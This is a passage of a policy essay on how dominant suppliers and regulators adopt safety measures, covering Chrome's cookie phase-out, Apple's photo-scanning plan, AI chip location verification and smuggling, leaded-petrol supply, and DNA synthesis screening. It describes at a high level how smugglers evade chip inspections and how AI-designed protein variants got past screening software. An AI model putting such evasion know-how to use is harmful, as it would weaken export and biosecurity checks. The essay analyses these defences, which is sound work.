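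### What third-party cookies do

A cookie is a short piece of text that a website stores in a visitor's browser, which sends it back on the next visit. A third-party cookie comes from a different domain than the one the person is visiting.

Suppose a news site and a shoe shop use the same advertising company. When someone opens the news site, their browser fetches an ad from the company's server, which sets a cookie containing the number 4817. When the same person opens the shoe shop's site, the browser contacts that server again and sends back 4817. The company now knows that one person visited both sites and can show that person shoe ads elsewhere. It can also limit how often the person sees an ad and check whether the ad led to a purchase.

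### Google's promise and its replacements

Chromium Blog's *Building a more private web* (2020) said that Google intended to phase out third-party cookies within two years, but only once replacements met the needs of users, publishers and advertisers. Google criticised browsers that simply blocked the cookies, arguing that this hurt ad-funded websites and encouraged fingerprinting, which is harder for users to control.

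Google's replacements, called the Privacy Sandbox, moved some of the advertising companies' work into the browser. With one replacement, Topics, Chrome matched the sites a person visited to a public list of 350 subjects and worked out the person's top five each week. An advertising company could ask for one subject from each of the last three weeks, so it would learn up to three interests but not which sites the person had visited.

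Another replacement, later named Protected Audience, let a shop advertise to people who had already visited it. The shop could have the browser record that a visitor was interested in running shoes. When that person opened a news site, the browser itself ran the auction for the ad space, so the shop could bid without tracking the person from site to site.

### Why the regulator suspected Google of favouring itself

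Publishers and advertising companies feared that Google would gain from the change at their expense. After receiving complaints, the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) opened an investigation in January 2021. The CMA's *Decision to accept commitments offered by Google* (2022) describes Google's position in the UK.

| Activity | Google's share |
|---|---|
| Web page views, through Chrome (2021) | 49% |
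| Search advertising | Over 90% |
| Value of ads bought through automated buying services | 50–60% |
| Value of ads sold through automated selling services | 50–60% |
| Display ads delivered by specialist ad servers | Over 90% |

A newspaper that sells ad space depends on third-party cookies to identify its readers across the web. Google collects data through its own services, such as Search and YouTube, so it could still have tracked people after its competitors lost the cookies. If ads on newspaper sites became less effective, advertisers might move some of their spending to search, where Google had few competitors. And because the ad auctions would have run inside Chrome, Google would have set the rules of a market in which it competed.

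Google need not have acted in bad faith, since the same change could both protect users and hurt competitors. The CMA never decided whether Google had broken the law.

Safari and Firefox had started blocking third-party cookies years before Google's reversal, as EFF (2024) noted. Apple and Mozilla had much less at stake, because Apple earns most of its money from devices and Mozilla had no large advertising business to protect. Their browsers also had a smaller share of page views worldwide in 2021, about 19% for Safari and 4% for Firefox, against 64.5% for Chrome. Publishers lost money because ad space on Safari and Firefox became worth significantly less than on Chrome, but they could still use third-party cookies to sell ads to Chrome's users.

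The CMA treated this as another sign of Chrome's power, since Safari and Firefox no longer offered publishers an effective substitute. Chrome's reach would have made Google's ban effective, and it was also why the regulator intervened.

### The binding commitments

In February 2022 the CMA accepted commitments from Google that were to last six years. Google had to consult other companies, publish test results and involve the CMA in designing the replacements. Google also promised not to design them in its own favour, and not to combine certain kinds of user data for advertising. The CMA's *Investigation into Google's 'Privacy Sandbox' browser changes* records that ING Bank monitored compliance with some of these commitments as an independent trustee.

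Google also had to wait at least 60 days before removing the cookies. If the CMA still had concerns, it could use that time to reopen its investigation and order Google to hold off. The commitments still allowed the removal, but Google could no longer choose the date alone, as it had when it phased out SHA-1 in Chrome. Apple had introduced App Tracking Transparency without such an agreement and was fined afterwards.

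### The delays and the 1% test

Google postponed the removal from early 2022 to late 2023, then to the second half of 2024. In its report for the first quarter of 2024, Google moved the start to early 2025, provided it could reach an agreement with the CMA. Computer Weekly attributes many of the delays to Google's efforts to satisfy the CMA and online marketers.

In January 2024 Google switched off third-party cookies for a random 1% of Chrome traffic. Three quarters of this traffic had Google's replacements for cookies, and the rest had neither cookies nor replacements. Companies could compare both parts with a control group that represented the existing system. The comparison showed how much money they would lose without cookies, and how much of it the replacements would recover.

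Publishers earned about 30% less per ad shown without the cookies, even with the replacements, according to the CMA's *Testing of Google’s Privacy Sandbox proposals* (2025). For a publisher whose visitors used Chrome as often as the worldwide average, and whose pages earned the same in every browser, total ad revenue would fall by about 19%:

0.645 × 0.30 ≈ 0.19

The true loss might have been smaller, because few companies had adopted the replacements and Google was still improving them. The test also gave some support to the suspicion of Google, because there was some evidence that its search and YouTube advertising would suffer less than its business of placing ads on other companies' sites. However, YouTube's losses were within the range that other advertising companies reported.

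### Google gives up twice

On 22 July 2024 Google announced that it would keep the cookies and let users choose whether to allow them. Anthony Chavez, the vice-president in charge, wrote in *A new path for Privacy Sandbox on the web* (Chavez, 2024) that the planned ban would require a lot of work from the industry.

NAI (2024), an American advertising industry group, welcomed the decision because it thought removing the cookies without an equivalent replacement would have seriously threatened competition. EFF accused Google of going back on its privacy promise. The UK's data protection regulator was also unhappy that the cookies would stay, according to AdExchanger's *The CMA Wants Updated Privacy Sandbox Commitments From Google By Next Month*.

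The CMA said in September that the new plan didn't resolve its competition concerns either. If people had answered as they did when Apple asked them about tracking, most would have refused the cookies, and publishers would have lost much of the same revenue.

On 22 April 2025, Google dropped the prompt as well. Chavez (2025) cited disagreement within the industry and changes in technology and regulation in *Next steps for Privacy Sandbox and tracking protections in Chrome*. Five days earlier, a US federal court had ruled that Google illegally monopolised parts of the advertising technology market. The ruling may have made Google less willing to enter another dispute with competitors.

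In October Google retired most of the replacements too, and *Update on Plans for Privacy Sandbox Technologies* (Chavez, 2025) gave low adoption as one reason. Chrome's notice about Topics, *Intent to Deprecate and Remove*, reported that it was used on 13% of page loads. The replacements had run into the bootstrapping problem again. They would have worked better if more companies had used them, but companies had little reason to invest in them while cookies still worked and Google kept postponing the deadline.

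The CMA released Google from the commitments on the same day that Google retired these tools, and only after Google had given up its plan to remove the cookies. All fifteen respondents to the CMA's consultation had objected to the release, some because Google could change its mind again. The CMA (2025) answered that its concerns had depended on the plan, and that it could investigate again if the plan returned.

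Google probably had other reasons to retreat besides the commitments. It earned money from ads on other companies' sites, and the cookie replacements performed poorly. But supervision gave opponents several years to object, and the test gave them evidence. A smaller browser maker could have imposed the same rule without commitments, supervision or a test, though with less effect.

### Apple's plan to check photos

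Apple announced its plan for iPhones and other Apple devices in the United States on 5 August 2021. Apple would have scanned only photos being uploaded to iCloud, its online storage, and only for copies of images that child protection organisations had already identified.

The phone would compute a fingerprint of each photo. A hash function such as SHA-1 gives a completely different result if one pixel changes, so Apple used a perceptual hash, which is designed to stay the same when someone resizes or compresses a picture. The phone would compare the fingerprint with a scrambled list that the phone's owner couldn't read, and attach the encrypted result to the upload. Nothing on the phone would reveal whether the photo had matched.

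Apple couldn't read the results either until an account had about 30 matches. Each match gave Apple one share of a secret key, and the shares work like points on a curve. Two points determine a line, three a parabola, and 30 a curve of degree 29. The key is the height at which the degree-29 curve crosses the vertical axis. With only 29 points, every value of the key is still possible. Above the threshold, Apple's staff would look at low-resolution copies of the matching photos and report confirmed cases.

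The threshold gave strong protection against chance errors. Suppose one innocent photo in a million matched by accident. Someone with 100,000 photos would have 0.1 false matches on average, and the probability of reaching 30 would be less than 1 in 10⁶⁰. This assumes errors are independent, which they would not be for 30 nearly identical photos of the same scene. Within weeks, researchers extracted a version of the hash function from Apple's software and produced different images with the same fingerprint. Apple said this was not the final version, and that a second check on its servers would catch such images.

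### Child protection and the fear of other uses

Child protection groups supported the plan, including the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, which receives reports of these images in the United States. The circulation of the images harms victims long after the abuse. Other large companies already searched for them on their own servers. Apple made 265 reports to the centre in 2020, while Facebook made more than 20 million. The services differ, and Facebook's count includes many copies of the same images, but it is hard to believe that Apple's customers stored so few of them.

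Critics mainly objected that the system could search for any image on its list. A government might demand that Apple add images of a banned protest or a religious leader, and phone owners couldn't see the change. Apple replied that it would refuse, that it would use the same list worldwide, and that every entry had to come from child protection organisations in at least two countries.

Apple might not have been able to keep this promise, because a government can pass a law and threaten to ban sales. In 2016 Apple resisted an FBI demand to help unlock a phone, partly by arguing that it would have to write new software. That argument would have been much weaker once every phone had a matching system. The plan would have made abuse easier, but the risk already existed, because governments could already demand software updates or searches of the photos on Apple's servers.

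The benefit was also limited, because an offender could avoid the check by switching off iCloud photo storage. Facebook's reports suggest that many offenders aren't that careful, so the system would probably still have caught some of them.

More than 90 civil society groups asked Apple to abandon the plan. On 3 September 2021 Apple paused it, citing feedback from customers, researchers and others. In December 2022 Apple announced that it had dropped the plan and would offer optional encryption that prevents it from reading or searching the photos people store in iCloud.

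Apple's design would have shown the company less than an ordinary search on its servers, but it met far more resistance than other companies' searches had. The main difference was that the check took place on the user's phone. People accept that a storage company has rules for its own computers, but many saw a search by their own phone as surveillance by something they had bought. Nobody established that most iPhone owners opposed it. But Apple advertises its phones as private, so distrust among some customers and most of the experts they listen to was damaging even if most owners didn't object.

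### Why successes alone mislead

If 20 companies each had the reach and the technical means to impose a fix, but only five still wanted to after the complaints, a list of successes would contain only those five. Because every company on the list was willing, a reader could overlook that willingness matters. Anyone who used the list to make predictions would then expect all 20 to succeed, when 15 would fail.

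Adding Chrome's cookie ban and Apple's photo scanning to the list of failures corrects only part of this error, because both companies announced their plans in public. The list still leaves out plans that a company's lawyers or sales staff stopped before anyone outside heard of them. The share of possible fixes that companies impose is therefore probably lower than even a careful count of public cases suggests.

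## Dominant suppliers of AI chips and chipmaking machines

Google and Apple could drop their plans because no government had ordered them to go ahead. The companies that supply AI chips have less choice, because governments can forbid them to sell abroad. Since 2022, the United States has used this power to keep the most advanced AI processors out of China. Many American lawmakers now want to use it to spread location verification, a safety technology that shows roughly where a chip is.

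### Three suppliers in a row

Most advanced AI processors depend on three companies. The Dutch firm ASML is the only maker of extreme-ultraviolet machines, which print the finest patterns onto silicon. TSMC, in Taiwan, uses these machines to make chips that other companies design. The market research firm TrendForce put TSMC's share of contract chipmaking revenue at about 71% in the third quarter of 2025, and its share of the most advanced chips is higher. Nvidia designs the processors, known as GPUs, that most AI developers buy. Estimates of its share of sales are usually over 80%, but lower if they include the chips that Google designs, and TSMC makes, for Google's own data centres.

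The three companies have different kinds of power over products they have already sold. An ASML machine needs the company's parts and engineers for years, whereas a GPU can keep working without any contact with Nvidia.

### Licences as leverage

A government can use export licences to impose rules on a dominant supplier's customers. It bans the export of a product without a licence, and can then attach conditions to the licence. American rules also cover many goods made abroad with American technology, so they apply to TSMC and ASML. The Dutch government has never allowed ASML to sell an extreme-ultraviolet machine to China.

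Nvidia has adapted its products to these rules. After the United States restricted the A100 and H100 chips in 2022, Nvidia designed the A800 and H800 for Chinese customers, according to The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Board Forms National Security, Export Control Panel* (2026). In April 2025 the government began requiring a licence to export the H20, another chip designed for China. Nvidia expected to lose up to $5.5 billion on inventory and purchase commitments, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia AMD Face New Restrictions on Chip Exports to China* (2025).

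The government has also loosened the rules. It let Nvidia sell the H20 again within months, and later said it would allow sales of the stronger H200 in return for a 25% payment to the United States, according to Roll Call's *Chip export bill advances in House Foreign Affairs* (2026). Both the restrictions and the uncertainty about future ones therefore give Chinese companies reason to look for other suppliers.

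Location verification came close to becoming a licence condition. rebuilding.tech's *Conditional export controls on AI chips* describes a scheme in which large foreign data centres could get a general authorisation only if they showed that their chips had not left the country. The scheme was part of the "AI diffusion" rules, which the Trump administration cancelled in May 2025.

### Smuggling and Chinese substitutes

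Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 660,000 H100 chips into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. Indictments and press investigations alone account for nearly 300,000. Epoch AI equates that to about a quarter of the computing power that China had bought legally or made itself, which implies a legal and domestic supply of about 1.2 million. The smuggled share of China's total would then be

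660,000 / (660,000 + 1,200,000) ≈ 0.35

or about a third. At the ends of the range it would be 19% and 57%.

Nvidia, however, said in October 2026 that the diversion found by the authorities and the press was tiny compared with China's existing capacity, according to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista* (2026). Epoch AI's count, based on much the same evidence, is too large to fit that description well.

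Smugglers often work through a buyer in a country where the sale is legal. In March 2026 US prosecutors alleged that an intermediary in Southeast Asia had bought about $2.5 billion of servers. They say about $510 million of these went to China within a few weeks in 2025, and that the accused used replica servers to deceive inspectors. Exame's *Nvidia exige rastreamento de chips para novos parceiros no Sudeste Asiático* (2026) summarises the charges, which no court has yet decided. C4ADS (2026), an American non-profit that investigates illicit trade, also found restricted chips reaching China through university purchases.

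China's own chips are a second way around the controls. Huawei sells AI processors, and the Chinese manufacturer SMIC makes advanced chips with ASML's older machines. ASML still expects about a fifth of its 2026 revenue to come from China. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argues that controls on chips and hardware alone will not stop China from developing advanced AI. That may well be right, but Chinese companies pay smugglers for many Nvidia chips, which suggests that they can't get enough good ones at home.

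### How the delay test works

The US agency that controls exports has no reliable way to track a chip after its first sale abroad, as AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* explains. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a 2024 IAPS paper by Brass and Aarne, proposed solving this by measuring how quickly a chip answers a message.

A server at a known place, called a landmark, sends the chip a random number. The chip signs the number with its built-in secret key and returns the signature. The landmark checks the signature and measures how long the reply took. Nobody can prepare the answer in advance, because the number is new each time. Neither an accomplice closer to the landmark nor a replica server can answer without the key.

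A signal in optical fibre travels about 200,000 km a second. If the reply arrives after t seconds, the signal has covered the distance twice, so the chip is at most

d = 200,000 · t / 2

kilometres away. A round trip of 10 milliseconds puts it within 1,000 km. A smuggler with a chain of radio links could come close to the speed of light in a vacuum, about 300,000 km a second, so a cautious inspector would allow for half as much distance again.

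| Round trip | Farthest distance by fibre | Farthest distance at the speed of light |
|---|---|---|
| 1 ms | 100 km | 150 km |
| 10 ms | 1,000 km | 1,500 km |
| 60 ms | 6,000 km | 9,000 km |

Suppose a data centre in southern Malaysia claims to have a certain chip, and there is a landmark in nearby Singapore. The nearest Chinese city is almost 2,000 km away, so a reply within 10 milliseconds rules out China even by the stricter measure. If the landmark were in Hanoi, less than 150 km from the Chinese border, the reply would have to arrive within about a millisecond to rule out China, including the time the chip needs to compute its signature.

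A slow reply proves very little about where a chip is. If the Malaysian chip takes 60 milliseconds to reply, it could be almost anywhere in China, or next to the landmark on a congested network. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) calls this one-sided evidence, because the chip's owner can add delay but can't remove it. An honest owner can therefore prove that a chip is where it should be, but the test can't prove that a smuggler's chip is in China.

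More landmarks make the result more precise, because each measurement gives a circle on the map and the chip must be where the circles overlap. The same paper reports locating one GPU to within 79 km where landmarks were close together, and another to within 298 km where they were sparse.

The test also depends on the key staying secret. Anyone who extracted it could put it in another machine near the landmark and ship the chip to China. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) therefore recommends stronger physical protection for the key.

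Location also doesn't show who is using a chip. Chinese companies can rent computing power in Malaysia over the internet, and a chip rented this way would pass every test. In November 2026 the US government announced new rules against such remote access.

### Why it matters that every chip answers

Smugglers can leave the software off their chips, so an inspector learns something from the test only if a chip's failure to respond is suspicious. That depends on whether honest owners usually install the software, just as whether Bob should have been suspicious of Alice's unsigned email depended on whether honest senders usually signed theirs.

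Imagine a million chips sold abroad, of which smugglers have 100,000, and suppose that smuggled chips never answer. If only 10% of honest owners take part, 810,000 honest chips are silent too, and a silent chip has an 11% chance of being smuggled:

100,000 / (100,000 + 810,000) ≈ 0.11

If 99% take part, only 9,000 chips with honest owners are silent, and the chance rises to 92%. Inspectors could then visit the last known buyer of each silent chip, if someone keeps a register of who bought each chip. Brass and Aarne suggest a central register for this.

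Their scheme needs no new hardware, and they estimate that it would cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) reports that a rudimentary version already works on the H100 and that chipmakers could deliver it in a firmware update. Complying would cost an honest data centre little, but it would put a smuggler out of business, and no fee or lost discount is likely to outweigh that. Website owners who ignored a browser's warning were mostly busy or short of money, whereas the most important holdouts here are trying to avoid the rule.

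### Nvidia's objections and its optional software

In August 2025 Nvidia opposed proposals to build remote off switches into its chips. Its *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* argued that such a feature would be "a gift to hackers and hostile actors". It cited the Clipper chip, a 1990s American encryption chip with built-in government access, in which researchers soon found serious flaws. GPUs run in medical scanners and air traffic systems, so an attacker who took control of a universal off switch could do enormous harm.

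This is a good argument against an off switch but a much weaker one against a location test, which only reads information. Nvidia made a similar distinction, saying that optional software under the user's control was acceptable.

The Cyberspace Administration of China had by then summoned Nvidia to explain whether its H20 chip contained a backdoor, which Nvidia denied, according to PC Gamer's *There is no such thing as a good secret backdoor says Nvidia*. When news of Nvidia's location software emerged that December, TRT World's *Nvidia developing chip location tech to curb AI processor smuggling* reported that the regulator had questioned whether such features could give the United States access to secure systems. A buyer who fears American control over its chips has a reason to choose Huawei, even if the software can only report a location.

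Nvidia released the software, called Fleet Intelligence, in May 2026. It is free, and data centre operators install it themselves to monitor temperature, power use and faults. It can also estimate a chip's location from delays in communication with Nvidia's servers. Nvidia says the software can't change how a GPU works. Jacobs pointed out in *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide* that an optional tool was unlikely to stop smuggling, because operators could decline it.

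Nvidia had little commercial reason to go further. It gets paid when it sells a chip, even if someone later takes that chip to China. Its industry group, the Semiconductor Industry Association, told Congress in March 2026 that mandatory tracking was "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, a congressman and former physicist who supports such a mandate, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that they could do it. The H100 prototype makes his account believable, although Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) notes that Nvidia put nothing in writing and did not respond when asked about it.

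Nvidia began to require the software in November 2026. At first, only cloud companies in Southeast Asia that wanted to become official partners, and so get preferred access to scarce chips, had to enrol (Tom's Hardware, *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*). On 12 November Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned after reports about his relationship with an executive of Megaspeed, a Singaporean customer under investigation for suspected smuggling. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. Huang returned 11 days later. On 30 November, the day before he was due to answer questions in Congress, Nvidia extended the requirement to all cloud companies outside the United States that specialise in AI, known as "neoclouds".

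That timing suggests that political pressure mattered more than the technology, which had hardly changed in a year. The requirement also has large gaps. Nvidia says that the software covers more than 100,000 GPUs, a small part of the number the company has sold. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* found no stated penalty for refusing. The software doesn't send its data directly to Nvidia and can't find smuggled chips by itself, according to a TechCrunch report quoted in Korea JoongAng Daily's *Nvidia tightens chip tracking ahead of Huang's congressional appearance*.

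### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025, would legally require what is now Nvidia's choice. A House committee approved it 42 to 0 in March 2026, according to ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* (2026). In early December congressional leaders agreed to include it in the annual defence bill, as Eastland reported in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. Congress still had to pass that bill, which it has done every year for half a century.

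The committee's version gives the Commerce Department up to a year to require a "chip security mechanism" on advanced chips sent abroad. It doesn't require the delay test, since periodic inspections at the buyer's site would also qualify. The department could also waive some requirements if they threatened American competitiveness. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, objects that owners can move incriminating equipment before an inspection they expect, and argues that inspections should be random. Rehman claims no legal expertise, but the alleged use of replica servers supports the objection.

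A ping is harder to fool, and researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology concluded in September that it was also the cheapest option, according to Infobae. The law's effect will therefore depend largely on which mechanism the department chooses.

The bill doesn't require an off switch. *The Chip Security Act*, published by the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which campaigns for the bill, quotes a clause saying that nothing in the bill requires mechanisms that hinder a chip's operation. If a chip turned up in Shanghai, officials would have evidence against the exporter, but the chip would keep running. Foster plans to propose a stricter law in 2027, under which an advanced processor would have to verify a licence before operating. That would enforce the rule automatically and also create the kind of central control that Nvidia warned about.

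### Chips already sold

Nvidia can put conditions on future deliveries, but it has much less influence over chips it has already delivered. It can offer their owners a firmware update, but smugglers won't install it. Even honest owners may not be able to take part fully, because Fleet Intelligence works on the Hopper generation, which includes the H100, but Nvidia offers attestation, the cryptographic proof of a chip's identity, only on the newer Blackwell and Vera Rubin generations. The H100 prototype suggests that Hopper hardware could support attestation too.

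*Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* describes a way to identify GPUs that have no usable key, using small physical differences between individual chips. This method gives weaker guarantees than a key would, and it still needs the owner's cooperation.

Nvidia could provide new chips, repairs and technical support only to customers whose older chips respond too. This would work on companies that plan to keep buying, but not on a shell company that makes one large purchase and disappears.

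Otherwise the old chips will matter less only as newer ones outnumber them. If the world's AI computing power doubled every year, today's chips would make up half of it after one year and an eighth after three. GPUs don't expire as website certificates do, and the smuggled ones are already in China.

ASML is in a stronger position because its machines need maintenance. The Match Act, another bill attached to the defence package, would originally have banned companies such as ASML from servicing restricted machines in China. The latest version would instead require them to get American permission. Either rule could affect machines that Chinese factories bought years ago.

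### The last maker of the lead additive

A sole supplier may not want a safety fix, as happened with leaded petrol. Refineries added tetraethyl lead to petrol to stop engines knocking, and lead from the exhaust damaged children's brains. Rich countries phased out leaded petrol from the 1970s, so the additive's makers gradually left the business. In 1998 the US Federal Trade Commission challenged an agreement under which one of them, Ethyl, had stopped production and bought its supply from its British competitor Octel. Octel, renamed Innospec in 2006, eventually became the only company still making the additive for cars.

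Innospec bribed officials to keep buying its leaded additive, when it could have announced a final delivery date and given its remaining customers time to upgrade their refineries. In March 2010, the US Securities and Exchange Commission alleged that the company had paid more than $6 million in bribes and kickbacks in Iraq and Indonesia, for contracts that brought in about $177 million. One payment was meant to ensure that a competing, lead-free additive failed a field test in Iraq. Innospec pleaded guilty to criminal charges in the United States that month, and its British subsidiary admitted in an English court to conspiring to bribe Indonesian officials. In 2014 an English court jailed two of Innospec's former chief executives.

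Algeria was the last country to stop selling leaded petrol for cars, in 2021. National bans and a United Nations campaign that began in 2002 were the main causes of the phase-out. If Octel had stopped supplying the lead additive sooner, the trade might not have ended at once, because the chemistry was old and another company could have started production. But a new producer would have had to build a dangerous plant for a shrinking market, so Octel probably had more power than anyone else to speed up the phase-out.

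Octel and Nvidia both show that a dominant supplier can delay a fix much more easily than it can impose one, though Nvidia did nothing like Octel's bribery. Nvidia delayed location checks by leaving its software optional. To impose them, it would have to follow up on millions of chips, including ones that their owners are hiding.

A government can overcome a supplier's reluctance by threatening to restrict its exports, as Congress is now doing with Nvidia. Britain had the same option with Octel, which made the lead additive for petrol and had its main plant in Cheshire. Britain banned the general sale of leaded petrol from 2000 but let Octel keep exporting the additive.

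## DNA suppliers and the screening of orders

Laboratories buy synthetic DNA from many competing companies, with no dominant supplier like Nvidia or Octel. The largest companies screen orders for dangerous sequences, but others can sell without screening. In November 2026 the US government tried to close part of this gap by telling the researchers it funds to buy only from suppliers that screen. A year earlier, a study led by Microsoft had shown that AI could help dangerous designs get past the screening software.

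### What a supplier can check

Cells build proteins from instructions in DNA, so a scientist who designs a protein on a computer needs the matching DNA before a cell can produce it. Most laboratories send the sequence to a supplier and receive the DNA by post. Someone who wanted to make a virus or toxin might need the same service, whether the design came from a public database or an AI model.

*How to secure the DNA supply chain*, a strategy from the American think tank IFP, argues that synthetic DNA is the most promising place to intervene because the supplier learns from each order what the customer wants and who the customer is. The supplier's software compares the sequence with databases of known pathogens and toxins. If it finds a match, an employee looks into the customer, the institution and the purpose before deciding whether to fill the order.

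Many large suppliers belong to the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, which has more than 40 members in 10 countries and sets a common screening protocol. As *Next Steps for Access to Safe, Secure DNA Synthesis* (2019) explains, members promise to supply genes from regulated pathogens only to genuine government, university, non-profit and industrial laboratories. The consortium represents "a majority of the global synthesis market", according to *Developing a Common Global Baseline for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* (2024), which gives no percentage.

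Companies that hold most of the market can still be a minority of suppliers. China alone has about 34% of the world's suppliers, according to ChinaTalk's *How the US and China Can Cooperate on AI Biorisk*, and only some of them, including the large firms BGI and Tsingke, are members. Market share is also a poor measure of safety here, because a person with bad intentions needs to find only one supplier that doesn't screen, even if most customers use one that does.

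Sentinel Bio, which funds work on this problem, has proposed targets for 2030. Monrad and colleagues (2026), in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, want more than 80% of suppliers to screen both orders and customers, and 90% to recognise dangerous sequences in realistic tests. If the 90% applies to the suppliers that screen, a supplier picked at random would catch a dangerous order with a probability of

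0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72

or 72%. A buyer who knew which suppliers didn't screen could avoid the checks altogether, so Monrad and colleagues also want policies and public statements to leave such a buyer guessing. Suppliers can make guessing riskier by reporting suspicious orders to the police, since a buyer who is merely refused can try the next company.

Even consortium members don't always check orders carefully. *Compounding asymmetries in nucleic acid synthesis screening* (2026) describes a test in which most suppliers, including members, shipped orders they should have questioned.

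### What AI did to the screening software

Most screening software checks whether an order resembles a sequence already on a list of known hazards. But two proteins with quite different sequences can fold into similar shapes and do the same job, and AI design tools can find such alternatives. In October 2023 Bruce Wittmann and Eric Horvitz of Microsoft used freely available tools to redesign one well-known toxin. Horvitz recounted on a Microsoft Research podcast that two large suppliers, Twist Bioscience and Integrated DNA Technologies, agreed to test their screening on thousands of the designs, and that it failed to detect them.

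The larger study, *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools*, appeared in *Science* two years later. Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues (2025) worked with four companies to test and patch the companies' screening, according to the journal's summary. They started from 62 toxins and 10 viral proteins and generated about 76,000 variants. Without making any of the variants, they used software to predict each one's shape, then scored how reliable the prediction was and how closely the shape matched the original. Variants that scored well on both counts were the most likely to work, so they were the most important for screening to catch.

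Before the patch, the software flagged nearly all the original proteins but missed many of the variants. One tool missed more than 75% of the potential toxins, according to a *Science* news story reposted by Event Frontier. After the patch, the software missed about 3% of variants, according to Science News' *AI-designed proteins test biosecurity safeguards*. Because the 75% figure is for one tool and the 3% figure is overall, a typical tool probably improved by less than the difference between them.

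The study measured whether software recognised the designs. Nobody knows how many of them would have been harmful, since a protein that looks right on a computer may do nothing in a cell. But the suppliers still needed to fix the software, because a tool that recognises only natural sequences will become less useful as more legitimate orders contain designed ones.

### How the patch reached suppliers

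Wittmann recalls that the makers of all the major screening tools patched the original weakness within a week or two. Microsoft lists contributors from Battelle, RTX BBN and Aclid, which all make such software. Since many suppliers can use the same tool, a few engineers could do the work for much of the industry, as Let's Encrypt did for websites.

Around July 2024, the team told the consortium's members about the weakness and where to get the updated software. James Diggans, who works for Twist and chairs the consortium's board, remembers that members were grateful for a ready-made solution, but there seems to be no public record of which members installed the update. Suppliers outside the consortium had to hear about it from their software maker or from the preprint that the team published that December. Suppliers that didn't screen orders had no screening software to update. At the time,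 no country legally required screening, so no authority could order a supplier to install anything.

The researchers kept the weakness secret until suppliers could get the patch, and then spent much longer deciding what to publish. The journal's reviewers wanted sensitive details that the team had left out. Eventually IBBIS, a biosecurity non-profit, agreed to hold the riskier data and code and to review each request for access. Qualified outsiders can therefore check the results, which they can't do with the secret findings behind the NSA's warning about cryptography.

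The patch will not last indefinitely. Diggans pointed out in October 2025 that the AI tools in the study were already two years old, and suggested repeating the exercise every six months. Tessa Alexanian of IBBIS, one of the study's authors, said that the updated software still relies on designed proteins being fairly similar to natural ones. She expects them to become less similar as AI gets better at designing proteins for a particular function.

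### Paying for checks that competitors skip

A supplier that screens carefully pays for something that mostly protects other people. Gammack, the head of a DNA company, writes in *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System* that screening is costly, delays some orders and sometimes means turning away revenue. A competitor that skips screening may win the order. Certificate authorities had the same reason to keep selling SHA-1 certificates. Like them, DNA suppliers have a forum where they can agree on good practice, but they have little power over companies that ignore it.

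Much of the cost of screening is staff time. Suppose a supplier receives 100,000 orders a year, its software flags 1% of them, and an employee needs an hour to review each one. The reviews take 1,000 hours, or more than half of one person's working year. If only one of the 100,000 orders is malicious, at least 999 of the 1,000 reviews will end in approval. A reviewer who almost never finds anything may become careless, much as people learn to click through browser warnings.

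In 2008, German DNA suppliers began drafting a code of conduct that relied on experts to examine the closest match to each order. *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies* (2026) describes how this proved expensive as DNA became cheaper, since the price of an hour's work hadn't fallen.

Suppliers control what laboratories can easily buy, so broad adoption of screening depends on a much smaller number of companies instead of thousands of laboratories. This is progress, but nobody in the industry can make those companies act together, so someone outside it has to.

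### The American policy of November 2026

Governments have taken an interest since at least 2006, when someone bought a fragment of smallpox DNA from a supplier that had not properly vetted the purchase. The United States published voluntary guidance in 2010. In 2024 it issued a framework that told federally funded researchers to buy only from suppliers that screened orders. President Trump ordered a replacement in May 2025, but his administration missed its deadline by 15 months, and in the meantime the old framework's requirements were unclear. Ram (2026) noted in *New DNA Screening Standard Has No Clear Playbook* that from 13 October suppliers were supposed to flag sequences based on what they do rather than what they resemble, but that the promised guidance hadn't appeared.

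The White House issued the new policy on 5 November 2026. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American non-profit that also works on biological threats, describes the main provisions in *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* Anyone who receives federal money for life sciences must buy synthetic DNA, RNA and the machines that make them from certified suppliers. Certified suppliers must verify their customers, screen orders of 50 or more units of DNA or RNA with approved software, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years. NIST, the US standards institute, will test the software and the suppliers. A researcher who breaks the rules can lose funding for up to five years, and the violation can count against the whole institution. The policy takes full effect in October 2027.

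The government is using its position as a customer here, and the adoption model from the first section shows where this works. Let V be a supplier's yearly profit and s the share of it that comes from federally funded laboratories. Those laboratories may not buy from an uncertified supplier, so d is 1. If the supplier gains nothing else from screening, it will comply when

s ≥ C/V

where C is the yearly cost of screening. A supplier that earns 2 million dollars and would have to spend 200,000 on screening complies if funded laboratories bring in at least 10% of its profit. A supplier that sells only to private or foreign customers has an s of zero, and no penalty reaches it.

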